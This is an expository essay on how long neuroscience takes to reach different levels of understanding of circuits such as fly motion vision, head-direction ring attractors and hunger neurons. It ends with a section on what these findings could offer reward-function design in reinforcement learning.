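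Results like these convinced many researchers that a fly's brain must contain a delay, a multiplication and a subtraction. The detector is defined without reference to neurons, which made it a natural example of an algorithm separate from its implementation. According to the paper on fly vision from which Marr and Poggio drew their levels, what researchers learn at higher levels helps them ask the right questions at lower ones. Motion vision supports this, since physiologists could learn from the detector which operations to look for, though not which cells to record from.

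### Finding the cells

The first candidates were the tangential cells, large neurons deep in the visual part of the fly's brain. Several groups recorded from them between 1968 and 1976. Such a cell's voltage rises with motion in one direction and falls with motion in the opposite direction, much like the detector's output. But each cell combines signals from hundreds of points in the image, so the comparison between neighbouring points had to happen earlier in the pathway.

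The earlier stages consist of repeated columns, roughly one for each facet of the eye, with about a hundred cell types in each. Anatomists knew most of these types, and Santiago Ramón y Cajal and Domingo Sánchez drew the ones now called T4 and T5 in 1915. But the cells were too small for physiologists to record from, so progress stalled until geneticists could target individual cell types in the fruit fly.

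*How Flies See Motion* (Borst and Groschner, 2023) describes a 2010 experiment in which Joesch and colleagues blocked the output of two types of cell near the eye. Blocking one type weakened the tangential cells' responses to moving edges that brighten the image (ON edges), and blocking the other weakened their responses to edges that darken it (OFF edges). Flies therefore have two sets of motion detectors, whereas the 1956 scheme had one.

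T4 cells detect ON edges and T5 cells detect OFF edges. In 2012 Schnell and colleagues blocked both types, and the tangential cells stopped responding to motion. In 2013 Bahl and colleagues found that flies with both types blocked no longer turned to follow a moving pattern. The same year, Maisak and colleagues recorded from T4 and T5 cells and found four subtypes of each, one each for forward, backward, upward and downward motion.

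The flies with blocked cells could still see. Borst (2024), in a lecture also called *How fly neurons compute the direction of visual motion*, compares their reactions to a single dark bar with those of normal flies. Normal flies turned strongly towards a bar moving from front to back, but hardly at all towards one moving from back to front. The flies with blocked cells reacted equally to both, and just as much to a change in brightness that had no direction.

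This is unusually good evidence that T4 and T5 play a causal role. The blocked flies still responded to the bar, so they were not blind or unable to turn. The cells that provide input to T4 and T5 do not distinguish directions, so information about direction first appears in T4 and T5, which makes their role instructive rather than merely permissive.

### The wiring map

Electron microscopists published the first connectome of part of this circuit in 2013, a detailed map of the inputs to T4 in 2017, and a comparison of T4 and T5 in 2019. The 2019 map covers seven columns in a block of tissue less than 0.2 millimetres across.

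All four subtypes of T4 receive signals from the same types of cell, but in different spatial arrangements. A T4 cell has branches in several neighbouring columns. Its most important inputs form three groups:

- Mi9, on the side where motion in the cell's preferred direction begins;
- Mi1 and Tm3, in the centre;
- Mi4, C3 and CT1, on the opposite side.

Mi9 is on the side that a T4 cell's preferred motion comes from, for example on the left for a cell that prefers rightward motion. In recordings published in 2017, Arenz and colleagues found that Mi9 and Mi4 respond more slowly than Mi1 and Tm3, so Mi9 and Mi4 can provide the delays.

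The map did not show whether each input excites or inhibits T4. Mi9 releases glutamate, which inhibits T4 because the glutamate receptor there lets in chloride. Borst had expected glutamate to be excitatory. In 2020 Fendl and colleagues found that the glutamate receptors sit mainly at the tips of T4's branches, where Mi9 connects.

### Two mechanisms in one cell

The 1956 detector needs only two groups of inputs, not three. Each half of it becomes selective by enhancement, since the delayed signal from one point amplifies the signal from the next. In 1965 Horace Barlow and William Levick proposed that in cells of the rabbit's retina, motion in the wrong direction instead sends a delayed signal that suppresses the next one.

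In *Complementary mechanisms create direction selectivity in the fly* (2016), Haag, Arenz and colleagues tested both ideas in T4 cells that prefer upward motion. They used a telescope to shine light into individual columns of the fly's visual system, first separately and then in sequence. If the response to a sequence is larger than the sum of the responses to its separate flashes, the first flash has enhanced the response to the second, and if it is smaller, the first flash has suppressed it.

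They found both effects in the same cells. Upward sequences enhanced responses in the lower part of each cell's receptive field, and downward sequences suppressed them in the upper part. They proposed a detector with three inputs, in which a delayed signal from one side multiplies the central signal and a delayed signal from the other side divides it. A 2017 paper reported the same for T5.

In a simple numerical example, combining enhancement and suppression doubles the ratio between the responses to the two directions. Suppose each delayed signal has a value of 1 at rest and 2 just after a flash, and the central signal is 1. Motion in the preferred direction gives 2 × 1 / 1 = 2, and motion in the opposite direction gives 1 × 1 / 2 = 0.5, a ratio of 4 to 1. Enhancement alone would give 2 and 1, and suppression alone would give 1 and 0.5, both ratios of 2 to 1.

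Haag and colleagues also simulated the downstream step that subtracts the outputs of detectors with opposite preferred directions. Single detectors behaved quite differently depending on whether they used enhancement, suppression or both, but the subtraction largely removed these differences. This helps explain why decades of experiments on behaviour and tangential cells had supported the 1956 scheme without revealing that it was incomplete at the level of single cells.

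The subtraction also differs from the original scheme. In 2015 Mauss and colleagues found that T4 and T5 excite cells called LPi, which inhibit tangential cells that prefer the opposite direction. When they silenced a group of LPi cells, the tangential cells still responded to their preferred direction, but motion the other way no longer made their voltage more negative. Flies therefore compute each direction once and reuse the result as an inhibitory signal.

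### How a neuron multiplies

Some voltage recordings cast doubt on the enhancement. The 2016 experiments measured calcium, an indirect sign of a cell's activity. In 2018, Gruntman and colleagues recorded the voltage of T4 cells and found no enhancement. Wienecke and colleagues found neither enhancement nor suppression in the voltage, and suggested that both arise when the cell converts voltage into a calcium signal.

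Groschner and colleagues (2022), in *A biophysical account of multiplication by a single neuron*, recorded the voltage of T4 cells and of their inputs in response to the same patterns. Their explanation depends on Mi9 being active in the dark and falling silent when its part of the image brightens. When a bright edge moves in the preferred direction:

1. In the dark, Mi9 keeps chloride channels in T4 open, so current leaks out easily.
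2. The edge reaches Mi9's part of the image and silences it. The channels close, and T4's electrical resistance rises.
3. The edge reaches the centre, where Mi1 and Tm3 excite T4. Because the resistance is higher, the same excitation changes the voltage more.
4. Only afterwards does Mi4 inhibit the cell.

In the opposite direction, the edge activates Mi4 first while Mi9 is still active, so both inhibit T4 when the excitation arrives.

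A standard equation for a simple neuron shows why this resembles multiplication and division. If chloride only adds a leak, the change in voltage is

V = E × gₑ / (gₑ + gᵢ + g₀),

where gₑ, gᵢ and g₀ are the conductances (how easily current flows) of excitation, inhibition and the cell's constant leak, and E is the largest change excitation could produce. With illustrative values of 60 millivolts for E and 1 for both gₑ and g₀, an isolated flash in the centre gives 60/3 = 20 millivolts, because Mi9 contributes an inhibition of 1. Motion in the preferred direction removes that inhibition and gives 60/2 = 30. Motion in the opposite direction adds another unit from Mi4 and gives 60/4 = 15.

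Groschner and colleagues tested the main steps. Applying glutamate to a T4 cell's branches halved the cell's resistance. During motion in the preferred direction, the resistance rose by 30 to 40 per cent just before excitation arrived. When they reduced the number of glutamate receptors, T4 cells responded strongly to motion in many directions instead of mainly one. A model with 14 parameters closely matched the cells' responses to stripes and edges at five speeds.

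In 2017, however, Strother and colleagues had silenced Mi9 and found that flies turned no less in response to moving ON edges. The downstream subtraction may explain this, because it can cancel much of the extra response to the wrong directions before that response affects behaviour. If so, an experimenter who measured only turning would have concluded that Mi9 hardly matters, although it makes single T4 cells much more selective.

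### Predicting activity from the connectome

In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) built a network from the connections of 64 types of cell. They did not know the properties of individual cells or the strengths of synapses, so they had a computer adjust these until the network could detect motion in videos. They did not fit the network to any recordings of neurons, yet its predictions agreed with measurements from 26 studies. For example, its T4 and T5 cells became selective for the direction of motion.

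Unlike the model of mouse visual cortex, the fly model can predict what happens when an experimenter silences a cell type. The evidence that it reaches the endpoint is weaker than you would expect from the number of studies, because the measurements already existed and many of them concern general preferences, such as whether a cell responds to ON or OFF edges. A model can get these preferences right and still fall well short of the noise ceiling for the cell's moment-to-moment activity.

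### The dates

The table gives the earliest date at which each endpoint can reasonably count as reached.

| Endpoint | Year | Years since 1956 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function known | 1956 | 0 | The beetle's turning, and an exact rule relating it to moving patterns |
| Algorithm known | 2016 | 60 | Enhancement and suppression in single T4 cells |
| Causal role shown | 2013 | 57 | Flies with T4 and T5 blocked no longer follow moving patterns |
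| Parts and wiring known | 2020 | 64 | Wiring maps for T4 and T5, plus the transmitters and receptors of T4's inputs |
| Activity predicted | 2024 | 68 | A model built from the connectome agrees with 26 studies |
| Algorithm verified in the parts, for T4 | 2022 | 66 | Recordings of voltage and resistance, and removal of glutamate receptors |
| Algorithm verified in the parts, for T5 | Not reached by February 2024 | At least 68 | Borst's account of what remains unknown |

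Specialists could dispute most of these years. The 1956 date for the function comes from experiments on a beetle, and the main early study of the fruit fly, by Karl Götz, appeared in 1964. Others might choose 1894, when Sigmund Exner proposed a neural circuit that compares the timing of signals from neighbouring points, but his proposal lacked the precise mathematical rule that Hassenstein and Reichardt supplied.

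The largest disagreement is about the algorithm. Before 2016, many researchers would have said they had known it since 1956, with decades of successful predictions to support them. They were right if the endpoint requires only an algorithm that explains the animal's turning. The later date applies if the endpoint also requires ruling out rival algorithms that lead to nearly the same behaviour.

The causal role of T4 and T5 is less controversial, although the blocking experiments show only that the cells are necessary. In 2014 Mauss and colleagues activated T4 and T5 with light and recorded responses in tangential cells. To test sufficiency for behaviour, one would activate a single subtype and see whether the fly turns.

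The date for the wiring depends on how much of the circuit must be mapped. T4 and T5 each receive input from at least seven types of cell, and researchers don't know what some of them contribute. If the whole visual region must be mapped, the date is 2025, when Nern and colleagues published a connectome of one optic lobe, with about 53,000 neurons of 732 types.

The date for predicted activity could move much earlier, to the 1980s, when Borst and Martin Egelhaaf repeatedly designed new patterns, simulated the detector's response and then recorded from tangential cells. The predictions were strikingly good, so anyone interested only in the circuit's output could have stopped studying it then.

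Introducing Borst's lecture in February 2024, Poggio said that Borst had solved the biophysics of motion vision "in almost all details". Borst considered the work on T4 nearly finished, but said at the same event that he could not yet explain enhancement in T5. The mechanism found in T4 cannot work there, because T5's slow input on that side excites the cell instead of inhibiting it. Even in T4, an explanation down to the ion channels would need more work, since Borst and Groschner still list as an open question why some of the input cells are slow and others fast.

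## How the endpoint changes the duration for other circuits

Fly motion vision took anywhere from 0 to 68 years to work out, depending on the endpoint. One circuit can't show whether such a wide range is normal. The sense of heading is a useful second case because theorists again proposed an algorithm long before anyone could look for it in identified cells. One difference is that researchers first asked how it works in rats, but have mostly answered the question in flies.

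### Head direction cells

In 1984 James Ranck reported cells in the rat's brain that fire rapidly only when the animal's head points in a particular direction. One cell might fire for north and another for south-east, wherever the rat is in the room. Skaggs, Knierim and colleagues point out in *A Model of the Neural Basis of the Rat's Sense of Direction* that this is hard to explain with a simple sensory mechanism. For example, a cell that responded to the sight of a lamp would fire for opposite head directions when the rat was on opposite sides of the lamp.

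Ranck described head direction cells only in a conference abstract and a conference volume. Taube (2025) writes in *The Discovery of Head Direction Cells* that a colleague persuaded Ranck to put off a full paper until the laboratory had a video system that could track two spots and so measure direction properly. Taube joined the laboratory in 1986 and recorded most of the cells in 1987, and the papers appeared in 1990.

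Other experiments showed what information the cells use. The cells keep their preferred directions for some time after the lights go out, although the directions gradually drift. They also partly keep these directions when an experimenter turns the rat in the dark, so they must receive signals from the balance organs of the inner ear. Landmarks influence the cells too, but only if the rat has learned to trust them. In one study, rats looked for food in a grey cylinder with a white card on the wall. The card had much less control over the cells in rats that experimenters had disoriented before each training session, presumably because those rats had seen the card as being in a different direction each time.

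### How a ring attractor works

A ring attractor is a network that can store a direction and update it as the animal turns. Its cells can be pictured in a circle, ordered by preferred direction, with each cell exciting itself and its neighbours and inhibiting the cells further away. The only stable state is then a single cluster of active cells, called a bump, whose position on the circle represents the animal's heading. The cells don't have to form a circle in the brain, as long as their connections follow this pattern.

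A toy version with eight cells, one for each compass point, shows how this works. Each active cell sends +1 to itself and its two neighbours and −1 to the other five. At each step, a cell is active if its total input is above zero. Suppose the cells for north-west, north and north-east are active:

- North receives 3, because all three active cells excite it.
- North-west and north-east each receive 1 + 1 − 1 = 1.
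- West and east each receive 1 − 1 − 1 = −1.
- The other three cells each receive −3.

The same three cells therefore stay active, and the network remembers north without any outside input.

Skaggs and colleagues added "rotation cells" to move the bump. These cells fire only when the animal is facing a certain direction and turning a certain way. In the toy version, every active cell sends an extra 1.5 to its clockwise neighbour while the animal turns right. East now receives −1 + 1.5 = 0.5 and becomes active. At the next step, north-west receives 1 + 1 − 1 − 1 = 0 and stops firing. North, north-east and east remain active, so the bump has moved one place clockwise. If the animal stops turning, the bump stays there.

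Small errors in this process accumulate, as they do in the rat's cells in the dark. The model corrects them with visual cells that each respond to a landmark at a certain angle from the head. Their connections to the head direction cells start out weak and strengthen when both are active. As a result, only a landmark that always appears in the same direction gains control of the bump.

Skaggs and colleagues published this model in 1995 as a refinement of one from 1991, and Zhang developed the mathematics in *Representation of spatial orientation by the intrinsic dynamics of the head-direction cell* (1996). Theorists thus had an algorithm within about ten years of the discovery, but no evidence that the brain uses it. Researchers had already reported cells in rats with the properties of rotation cells, though nobody knew whether those cells had the required connections.

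### The bump in the fly's brain

In *Neural dynamics for landmark orientation and angular path integration* (2015), Seelig and Jayaraman held a fruit fly's head still while it walked on a floating ball, surrounded by a screen that turned as the fly turned. They recorded from neurons that divide the ellipsoid body, a ring-shaped structure, into 16 wedges. A single bump of activity moved around the ring as the fly changed direction.

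When the screen showed two identical stripes on opposite sides, there was still only one bump, so the bump did not simply copy the image. In darkness, it continued to follow the fly's turns, with growing errors, and when the fly stood still, the stored direction sometimes lasted more than 30 seconds. Seelig and Jayaraman called these findings only "suggestive of" a ring attractor, because the bump might have been a copy of a signal produced by another circuit.

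Kim, Rouault and colleagues (*Ring attractor dynamics in the Drosophila central brain*, 2017) tested this by creating a second bump with a laser. As the new bump formed, the fly's own bump faded away. After they turned the laser off, the new bump settled at a normal level of activity and either stayed in place for several seconds or slowly drifted away.

The toy network behaves in the same way. Suppose the bump is at north and the laser adds 4 to the inputs of the south-east, south and south-west cells. Each receives −3 + 4 = 1 and becomes active. At the next step the southern cells inhibit the northern ones, so north receives 3 − 3 = 0 and falls silent, along with its neighbours. The southern bump then persists without the laser.

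Kim and colleagues also considered other networks that allow only one active group. In a winner-take-all network, where each cell only inhibits the others, a disturbed bump of activity should sometimes vanish and reappear far away. The real bump drifted to neighbouring positions, as expected if neighbouring cells excite one another.

They then compared two kinds of ring attractor, one with narrow excitation and uniform inhibition, and one in which a cell's effect on the others changes smoothly around the whole ring. In the second model, making the bump jump further takes more laser power. The power needed for jumps of 90 and 180 degrees did not differ significantly, but this is weak evidence for the first model because small experiments often miss real differences. The bump also jumped in response to weaker input than the second model allows, which is clearer evidence against that model.

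The laser experiment hardly affected the flies' behaviour, so it did not show that flies use the bump to steer. In 2018 Giraldo and colleagues silenced the same neurons in flies that were keeping an artificial sun at a chosen angle, and the flies headed towards the sun instead.

### The fly's wiring

Modellers still had to guess which neurons connect to which, mostly from where their branches overlap under a light microscope. Turner-Evans, Jensen and colleagues (2020), in *The neuroanatomical ultrastructure and function of a biological ring attractor*, traced the connections with electron microscopy and used gene activity to identify the transmitters. The compass neurons that carry the bump release an excitatory transmitter and synapse onto one another within each wedge. They also drive a second type, called Δ7, which appears to inhibit compass neurons tuned to distant directions. In recordings,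 Δ7 activity peaked across the circle from the compass neurons' bump, as the theory implies.

Turner-Evans and colleagues also blocked the compass neurons' output by warming flies that carried a temperature-sensitive gene. The neurons' activity no longer formed a bump, but rose around the entire ring whenever the fly turned and soon fell again. The bump should have survived if the neurons were copying a heading from elsewhere, so they help to create the signal they carry.

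This wiring map was partial, identifying only about 60 per cent of the inputs in the two main regions. The fly also turned out to have more types of neuron than the models needed, with several apparently supplying excitation and several inhibition. Hulse, Haberkern and colleagues (2021) then published the first complete map of the surrounding region, which has about 3,000 neurons, in *A connectome of the Drosophila central complex reveals network motifs*. This map comes from a single fly and does not show gap junctions or the neuropeptides that carry signals between cells without a synapse. Someone who counts those as part of the wiring would consider the map unfinished.

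### What is missing in mammals

The Simons Foundation's *In Fruit Fly Brain, A Ring for Navigation* (2017) quotes Vivek Jayaraman, who led the fly work, calling the fly's compass "the clearest, cleanest example that we have of a neural ring attractor". There is no comparable example in rats, where the question began. Rats' head direction cells are spread across many brain areas and are hard to sort into types, so experimenters cannot easily pick out the ones they want to record from or silence.

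Some evidence supports a ring attractor in mammals. Head direction cells shift their preferred directions together when the surroundings change, and *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables* cites recent work in which the population's activity stays on a one-dimensional ring. But the same paper says that nobody has yet been able to measure how these neurons are connected. *Online learning for orientation estimation during translation* also notes that the detailed circuit diagram has never been established, so modellers have to make many choices without data.

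Many models assume that cells in the lateral mammillary nuclei, deep in the rat's brain, excite one another. This assumption looks wrong, because *A Spiking Neural Network Model of Rodent Head Direction* reports that anatomists have found no sign of such connections. Mammals could still have a ring attractor, but it would be in another area or built from inhibition, unlike the one in those models. In 2023, *Neural dynamics and architecture of the heading direction circuit in zebrafish* still said that a mechanistic understanding of the circuit in vertebrates was lacking.

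A circuit's causal role is easier to show than its wiring. Turner-Evans and colleagues cite experiments from 2012 and 2017 as evidence that disturbing the rat's system causes errors when the animal tracks its position from its own movements. The causal role was therefore shown by about 2017, but the wiring is still unknown more than 40 years after Ranck's report.

### Six circuits compared

The table adds four more circuits. As with the fly's dates, each year is the earliest reasonable one. The last column gives the number of years from the start to the first and last endpoints, counting up to 2026 for any endpoint not yet reached.

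| Circuit | Start | Function known | Algorithm known | Causal role shown | Parts and wiring known | Activity predicted | Algorithm verified in the parts | Span in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fly motion vision | 1956 | 1956 | 2016 | 2013 | 2020 | 2024 | 2022 (T4 only) | 0 to 68 |
| Heading (answered in the fly) | 1984 | 1990 | 2017 | 2018 | 2021 | not reached | 2020 | 6 to at least 42 |
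| Dopamine prediction errors | 1986 | 1997 (disputed) | not reached | 2013 | not reached | not reached | not reached | 11 to at least 40 |
| Hunger neurons | 1998 | not reached | not reached | 2005 | not reached | not reached | not reached | 7 to at least 28 |
| Barn owl sound localisation | 1971 | 1981 | 1990 | 1993 | not reached | not reached | not reached | 10 to at least 55 |
| Crab and lobster stomach rhythm | 1972 | 1972 | 1980 | 1980 | 1982 | not reached | 1982 | 0 to at least 54 |

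The last four rows are rougher than the first two. They use the dates of well-known papers, and a specialist could move most of them by several years or find a less famous result that fills an empty cell. The evidence for them is as follows:

- *Dopamine.* In 1986 Wolfram Schultz described how monkeys' dopamine neurons respond to signals that food is available. In 1997 he, Peter Dayan and Read Montague argued that the cells report the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it predicted. In 2013 Steinberg and colleagues activated the cells in rats just as a fully predicted reward arrived, and the rats learned about a cue that they would normally have ignored. Physiologists know many of the cells' inputs but have not traced the whole calculation.
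- *Hunger neurons.* In 1998 researchers identified cells in the mouse hypothalamus that fasting activates. In 2005 two groups killed these cells in adult mice, which then ate far less. What the cells' activity tells the rest of the brain is still a matter of debate.
- *Barn owl.* Roger Payne showed in 1971 that owls can catch prey in complete darkness by hearing. In 1981 Moiseff and Konishi played sounds through earphones and found that owls turn according to the difference in arrival time. Carr and Konishi described the delaying fibres and the cells they reach in 1990. Wagner showed in 1993 that damage to the owl's map of auditory space impairs localisation. These studies matched Jeffress's algorithm to cells, but they did not change a delay and check that the owl turned to a different place.
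- *Stomach rhythm.* Donald Maynard described the circuit and its rhythm in 1972. Selverston and Miller killed single identified cells and reported in 1980 what each contributes. In 1982 Eisen and Marder used the same technique to separate the synapses of the electrically coupled cells in the pacemaker group. These dates cover the general plan of the circuit, not the settings in any one animal.

To count in the column for predicted activity, a model must predict the activity of cells throughout the circuit, the same standard that gave fly motion vision its date of 2024. If narrower predictions counted, the heading circuit would have reached this endpoint in 2017, when Kim and colleagues' model correctly predicted how strong an input would make the bump jump.

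Researchers can reach the endpoints in different orders. They described the function of fly motion vision long before they showed its causal role, but with the hunger neurons they showed the causal role first and still lack an exact account of the function. Progress can also be faster, as with the stomach rhythm, where researchers reached five of the six endpoints within ten years. The circuit for that rhythm has a small number of large neurons that physiologists can recognise from one animal to the next.

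### Counting unfinished questions

To compare the endpoints, we need a typical duration for each. Taking the median of only the circuits that have reached an endpoint usually underestimates the duration, because it leaves out the slow cases that are still unfinished. For those, we know only that the duration is at least the time elapsed so far.

Four circuits have reached the endpoint "algorithm known", after 8, 19, 33 and 60 years, a median of 26. The two unfinished circuits have already taken 28 and 40 years. If researchers found both algorithms today, the median for all six circuits would be 30.5 years. If they never found them, it would be 46.5, halfway between 33 and 60. The median for all six therefore lies between 30.5 and 46.5 years, so the estimate of 26 is too low.

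Medical statisticians have the same problem with patients who are still alive when a trial ends, and they usually handle it with the Kaplan–Meier method. It counts each case for as long as there is information about it:

1. At 8 years, one of six questions is answered, so 5/6 remain open.
2. At 19 years, one of the remaining five is answered, which leaves 4/6.
3. At 28 years, the hunger neurons drop out of the count, because nobody yet knows what happens to them after that.
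4. At 33 years, one of the three circuits still in the count is answered. The share left open is 4/6 × 2/3, or 44 per cent.

The estimated median is 33 years, when the share first falls below half. This estimate is very uncertain because there are only six circuits, so the next table gives only the limits that follow from the durations themselves.

| Endpoint | Circuits that reached it | Median if unfinished cases are dropped | Median if they are counted |
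|---|---|---|---|
| Function known | 5 of 6 | 6 years | 8 years |
| Causal role shown | 6 of 6 | 24.5 years | 24.5 years |
| Algorithm known | 4 of 6 | 26 years | 30.5 to 46.5 years |
| Algorithm verified in the parts | 3 of 6 | 36 years | at least 38 years |
| Parts and wiring known | 3 of 6 | 37 years | at least 38.5 years |
| Activity predicted | 1 of 6 | 68 years | at least 48 years |

The median gap between knowing the function and predicting the activity is at least 40 years, and between the function and the wiring it is about 30 years or more. Fly motion vision is therefore towards the slow end of this group, but it is not unusual. The last row also shows that dropping unfinished cases doesn't always give too low a figure, because its 68 years come from a single circuit and the data allow a median above or below that.

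### Choosing a starting date

All these durations depend on the starting date, which is hardest to choose for the barn owl because Jeffress proposed the algorithm in 1948 for hearing in general. Physiologists confirmed it in the owl in 1990. That was 42 years after Jeffress's proposal, 19 years after Payne's 1971 study of owls, and 12 years after Knudsen and Konishi found a map of auditory space in the owl's brain in 1978. If the endpoint required only a correct proposal, it would fall in 1948, 23 years before Payne's study.

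The duration for the heading circuit also depends on which species is counted. The fly's wiring map came 37 years after Ranck's report on rats but only six years after the first recordings of the fly's bump. The longer figure measures how long it took to learn how any animal keeps track of its heading, and the shorter one measures how long it takes to work out a circuit once the right cells are visible. The rat's circuit has still not been worked out.

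New tools distort the durations more generally. Researchers took 57 years to show the causal role for fly motion vision (1956 to 2013), 27 for dopamine (1986 to 2013) and 34 for heading (1984 to 2018). These durations differ mostly because people first asked the questions at different times. All three had to wait for ways to control chosen types of cell, which became common only in the 2000s and 2010s. It would be a mistake to conclude from the durations that dopamine was twice as easy as fly motion vision, or to expect a question first asked today to take as long as one from 1956.

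### Choosing famous cases

People who write about how long neuroscience takes tend to choose circuits they have heard of, usually because the research went well. Suppose researchers started on ten circuits in 1980, worked out three of them after 10, 20 and 30 years, and are still working on the other seven. A textbook would probably describe the three, which took a median of 20 years. The median for all ten is more than 46 years.

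The six circuits in the table have this bias. Three of them, in the owl, the fly and the lobster, are standard examples of success. The bias is subtler for heading. Turner-Evans and colleagues chose the fly for its small brain, identifiable neurons and genetic tools, so the date in the table comes from the animal in which the problem was easiest to solve. Including unfinished circuits such as the hunger neurons reduces the bias but can't remove it, because a circuit on which nobody made progress would not have been considered for the table. The medians are therefore more likely to be too short than too long.

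A fairer sample would select circuits from the time research on them began, whether or not they were later understood. Someone could draw a hundred circuits at random from the abstracts for the 1984 Society for Neuroscience meeting, which include Ranck's first announcement of head direction cells, and find out what became of each. Many would probably have no date for any endpoint beyond the first.

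### Losing an endpoint again

Researchers also sometimes reopen a question after the date that the table gives as final. For 25 years most neuroscientists accepted that dopamine neurons signal reward prediction errors. If an animal expects 0.8 units of juice and gets 1, the error is 0.2, and it should raise its prediction. If it gets nothing, the error is −0.8, and it should lower its prediction.

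In 2022 Jeong and colleagues measured dopamine release in mice and argued that a different rule fits better. They proposed that the animal looks back from a reward to what came before it, and that dopamine marks events whose causes are worth learning. Looking backwards can give a different probability from looking forwards. Suppose a light comes on 100 times, juice follows 50 of those times, and juice never comes without the light. The probability that juice follows the light is 0.5, but the probability that the light preceded any given juice is 1.

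Qian and colleagues defended the older theory in 2025, reporting that a prediction-error model could explain dopamine signals in this kind of experiment if it also represents the time between trials. The dispute is partly about how flexible the theory may be, because a model will fit more results if researchers can choose how it represents time. A fairer comparison would fix each model's settings on one experiment and use them to predict the results of another.

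If the newer account is right, 1997 no longer counts as the date when dopamine's function became known, and the question has been open for at least 40 years. The median for "function known" would still be 8 years, because it depends on the third and fourth shortest durations, which belong to the heading and owl circuits. Steinberg and colleagues' finding would also stand, because activating the cells made rats learn, regardless of what the cells normally signal.

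Other endpoints can also come into doubt after researchers claim to have reached them, as happened with the worm's wiring and the fly's motion algorithm. A cautious historian would therefore record both when researchers first claimed each endpoint and when they last had good reason to doubt it.

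## Which endpoint a finding must reach to inform reward design

Some AI researchers hope to learn from how brains decide what is good or bad for an animal, because they have to make the same decision for the systems they build. They can ignore anything about the circuit that their machine doesn't need, so they may not have to wait for a finding to reach the endpoint a physiologist would choose.

In reinforcement learning, an AI system (the agent) tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and learns to act so that its rewards add up to as much as possible. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* (2024) writes the total as

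R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …,

where R₀ is the first reward and γ, the discount factor, is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Reward design is the job of choosing the reward function, the rule that sets each reward.

Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain to help make future AI safe, points out in *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025) that an agent's reward function takes very little code but largely determines what the agent becomes good at. AlphaZero, a program that learns board games by playing against itself, gets +1 for winning and −1 for losing, and it would learn to lose if the signs were swapped.

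Byrnes thinks the brain has a reward function too, mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem, with rules such as "pain is bad" and "eating when hungry is good". He accepts that neuroscientists disagree about whether the brain does reinforcement learning, and says much of the disagreement is about how broadly to define the term.

### What a designer could borrow

Research on a brain circuit could help a designer with four things:

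- *The variables*, meaning what the reward depends on, such as blood sugar, temperature or contact with others.
- *The form*, meaning how much the reward changes with each variable and how several needs combine.
- *The link to learned concepts.* Genes can build a detector for a small skittering shape, but they cannot contain the idea "my friend is upset", which each brain has to learn. Something must connect such learned ideas to the reward.
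- *Behaviour outside the usual range.* A capable agent may reach situations that no animal has been in, and the designer needs to know what the rule would reward there.

### Hunger neurons

The hunger neurons in the duration table, called AgRP neurons after a protein they release, are a useful test because physiologists showed their causal role early. They are in the arcuate nucleus of the hypothalamus. According to *Hunger and Satiety Gauge Reward Sensitivity* (2017), they respond to low glucose, taste, and hormones such as leptin, which fat cells release.

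The 2005 experiments that destroyed AgRP neurons in adult mice differed somewhat in their methods and results, but *Arcuate AgRP neurons and the regulation of energy balance* (2012) reports that they all showed that sudden loss of these cells causes life-threatening anorexia. In one experiment, researchers engineered mice so that diphtheria toxin would kill only their AgRP neurons. *Preclinical models for obesity research* (2016) notes that mice given the toxin as adults stopped eating, while mice given it as newborns ate almost normally. Other circuits presumably took over in the young mice, so the neurons are necessary for normal feeding only if the animal loses them as an adult.

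In 2011 two groups did the opposite experiment. One activated the cells with light and the other with a drug that affects only engineered cells. Mice that had already eaten began looking for food and eating it within minutes.

An engineer who knew only these results could have written at least three programs for an agent that eats. Let A be the activity of the hunger neurons:

- *Relief.* The agent gets a reward of −A at every moment. Eating lowers A and so ends the penalty.
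- *Amplification.* The agent gets a reward of A times the amount it eats, so food is worth more when A is high.
- *Command.* A has nothing to do with reward. When it is high, the agent simply starts looking for food.

All three agents would starve without the cells and eat when an experimenter activated them, but they would otherwise behave very differently. The relief agent would gain from anything that lowers A, including damage to its own hunger sensor. The amplification agent would gain by letting itself get hungry before a meal, because ten units of food earn a reward of 10 when A is 1 but 50 when A is 5, and nothing penalises the wait.

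Better evidence came in 2015, when several groups recorded from AgRP neurons in awake mice. *Arcuate hypothalamic AgRP and putative POMC neurons show opposite changes in spiking* (2015) describes changes within minutes, and even seconds, in response to feeding and to cues that predict food. The AgRP neurons fall silent when a hungry mouse sees or smells food, often before its first bite. In the same year, Nicholas Betley, Scott Sternson and colleagues reported that the activity of these neurons is unpleasant, since mice learned to avoid flavours and places paired with it.

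These results favour the relief program, but they don't explain why the mouse would go on to eat if the sight of food already ends the penalty.

Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal*, activated the cells only before the mice had access to food, yet the mice still ate for tens of minutes afterwards. *Sustained NPY signaling enables AgRP neurons to drive feeding* (2019) traced this lingering hunger to neuropeptide Y, one of three chemical signals that the cells release. Deleting it abolished light-evoked eating, while deleting either of the others did not.

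Chen and colleagues also found that activating the cells could make mice prefer whatever was paired with the activation, the opposite of what Betley's group had reported. Both results could hold if the activity is unpleasant while there is no food and makes food more rewarding once it arrives. An engineer would then have to combine relief from the unpleasant state with the increase in food's reward, and would need to know how strong each is.

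It isn't clear what the activity measures either. In mice with unlimited food, the cells fire more in the afternoon than in the morning, although mice eat very little at that time of day. *A hypothalamic circuit for anticipating future changes in energy balance* (2025) reports that activity also rises rapidly when somebody takes the food away. The cells seem to respond partly to an expected shortage.

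Researchers showed the cells' causal role ten years before they learned that the cells stop firing at the sight of food, and they still disagree about the cells' function. An engineer could learn from the causal experiments where to look for a reward signal, but not which program to write.

### Reward as a fall in drive

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, began with a formula instead of a cell type. They define a drive D as the distance between the body's state and an ideal state, or set point. The reward for an outcome is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

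r = D(before) − D(after).

Suppose the set point for energy is 100 and D is the squared distance from it:

| Change in the body's state | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 to 90 | 400 | 100 | 300 |
| 90 to 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 100 to 110 | 0 | 100 | −100 |
| 80 to 120 | 400 | 400 | 0 |

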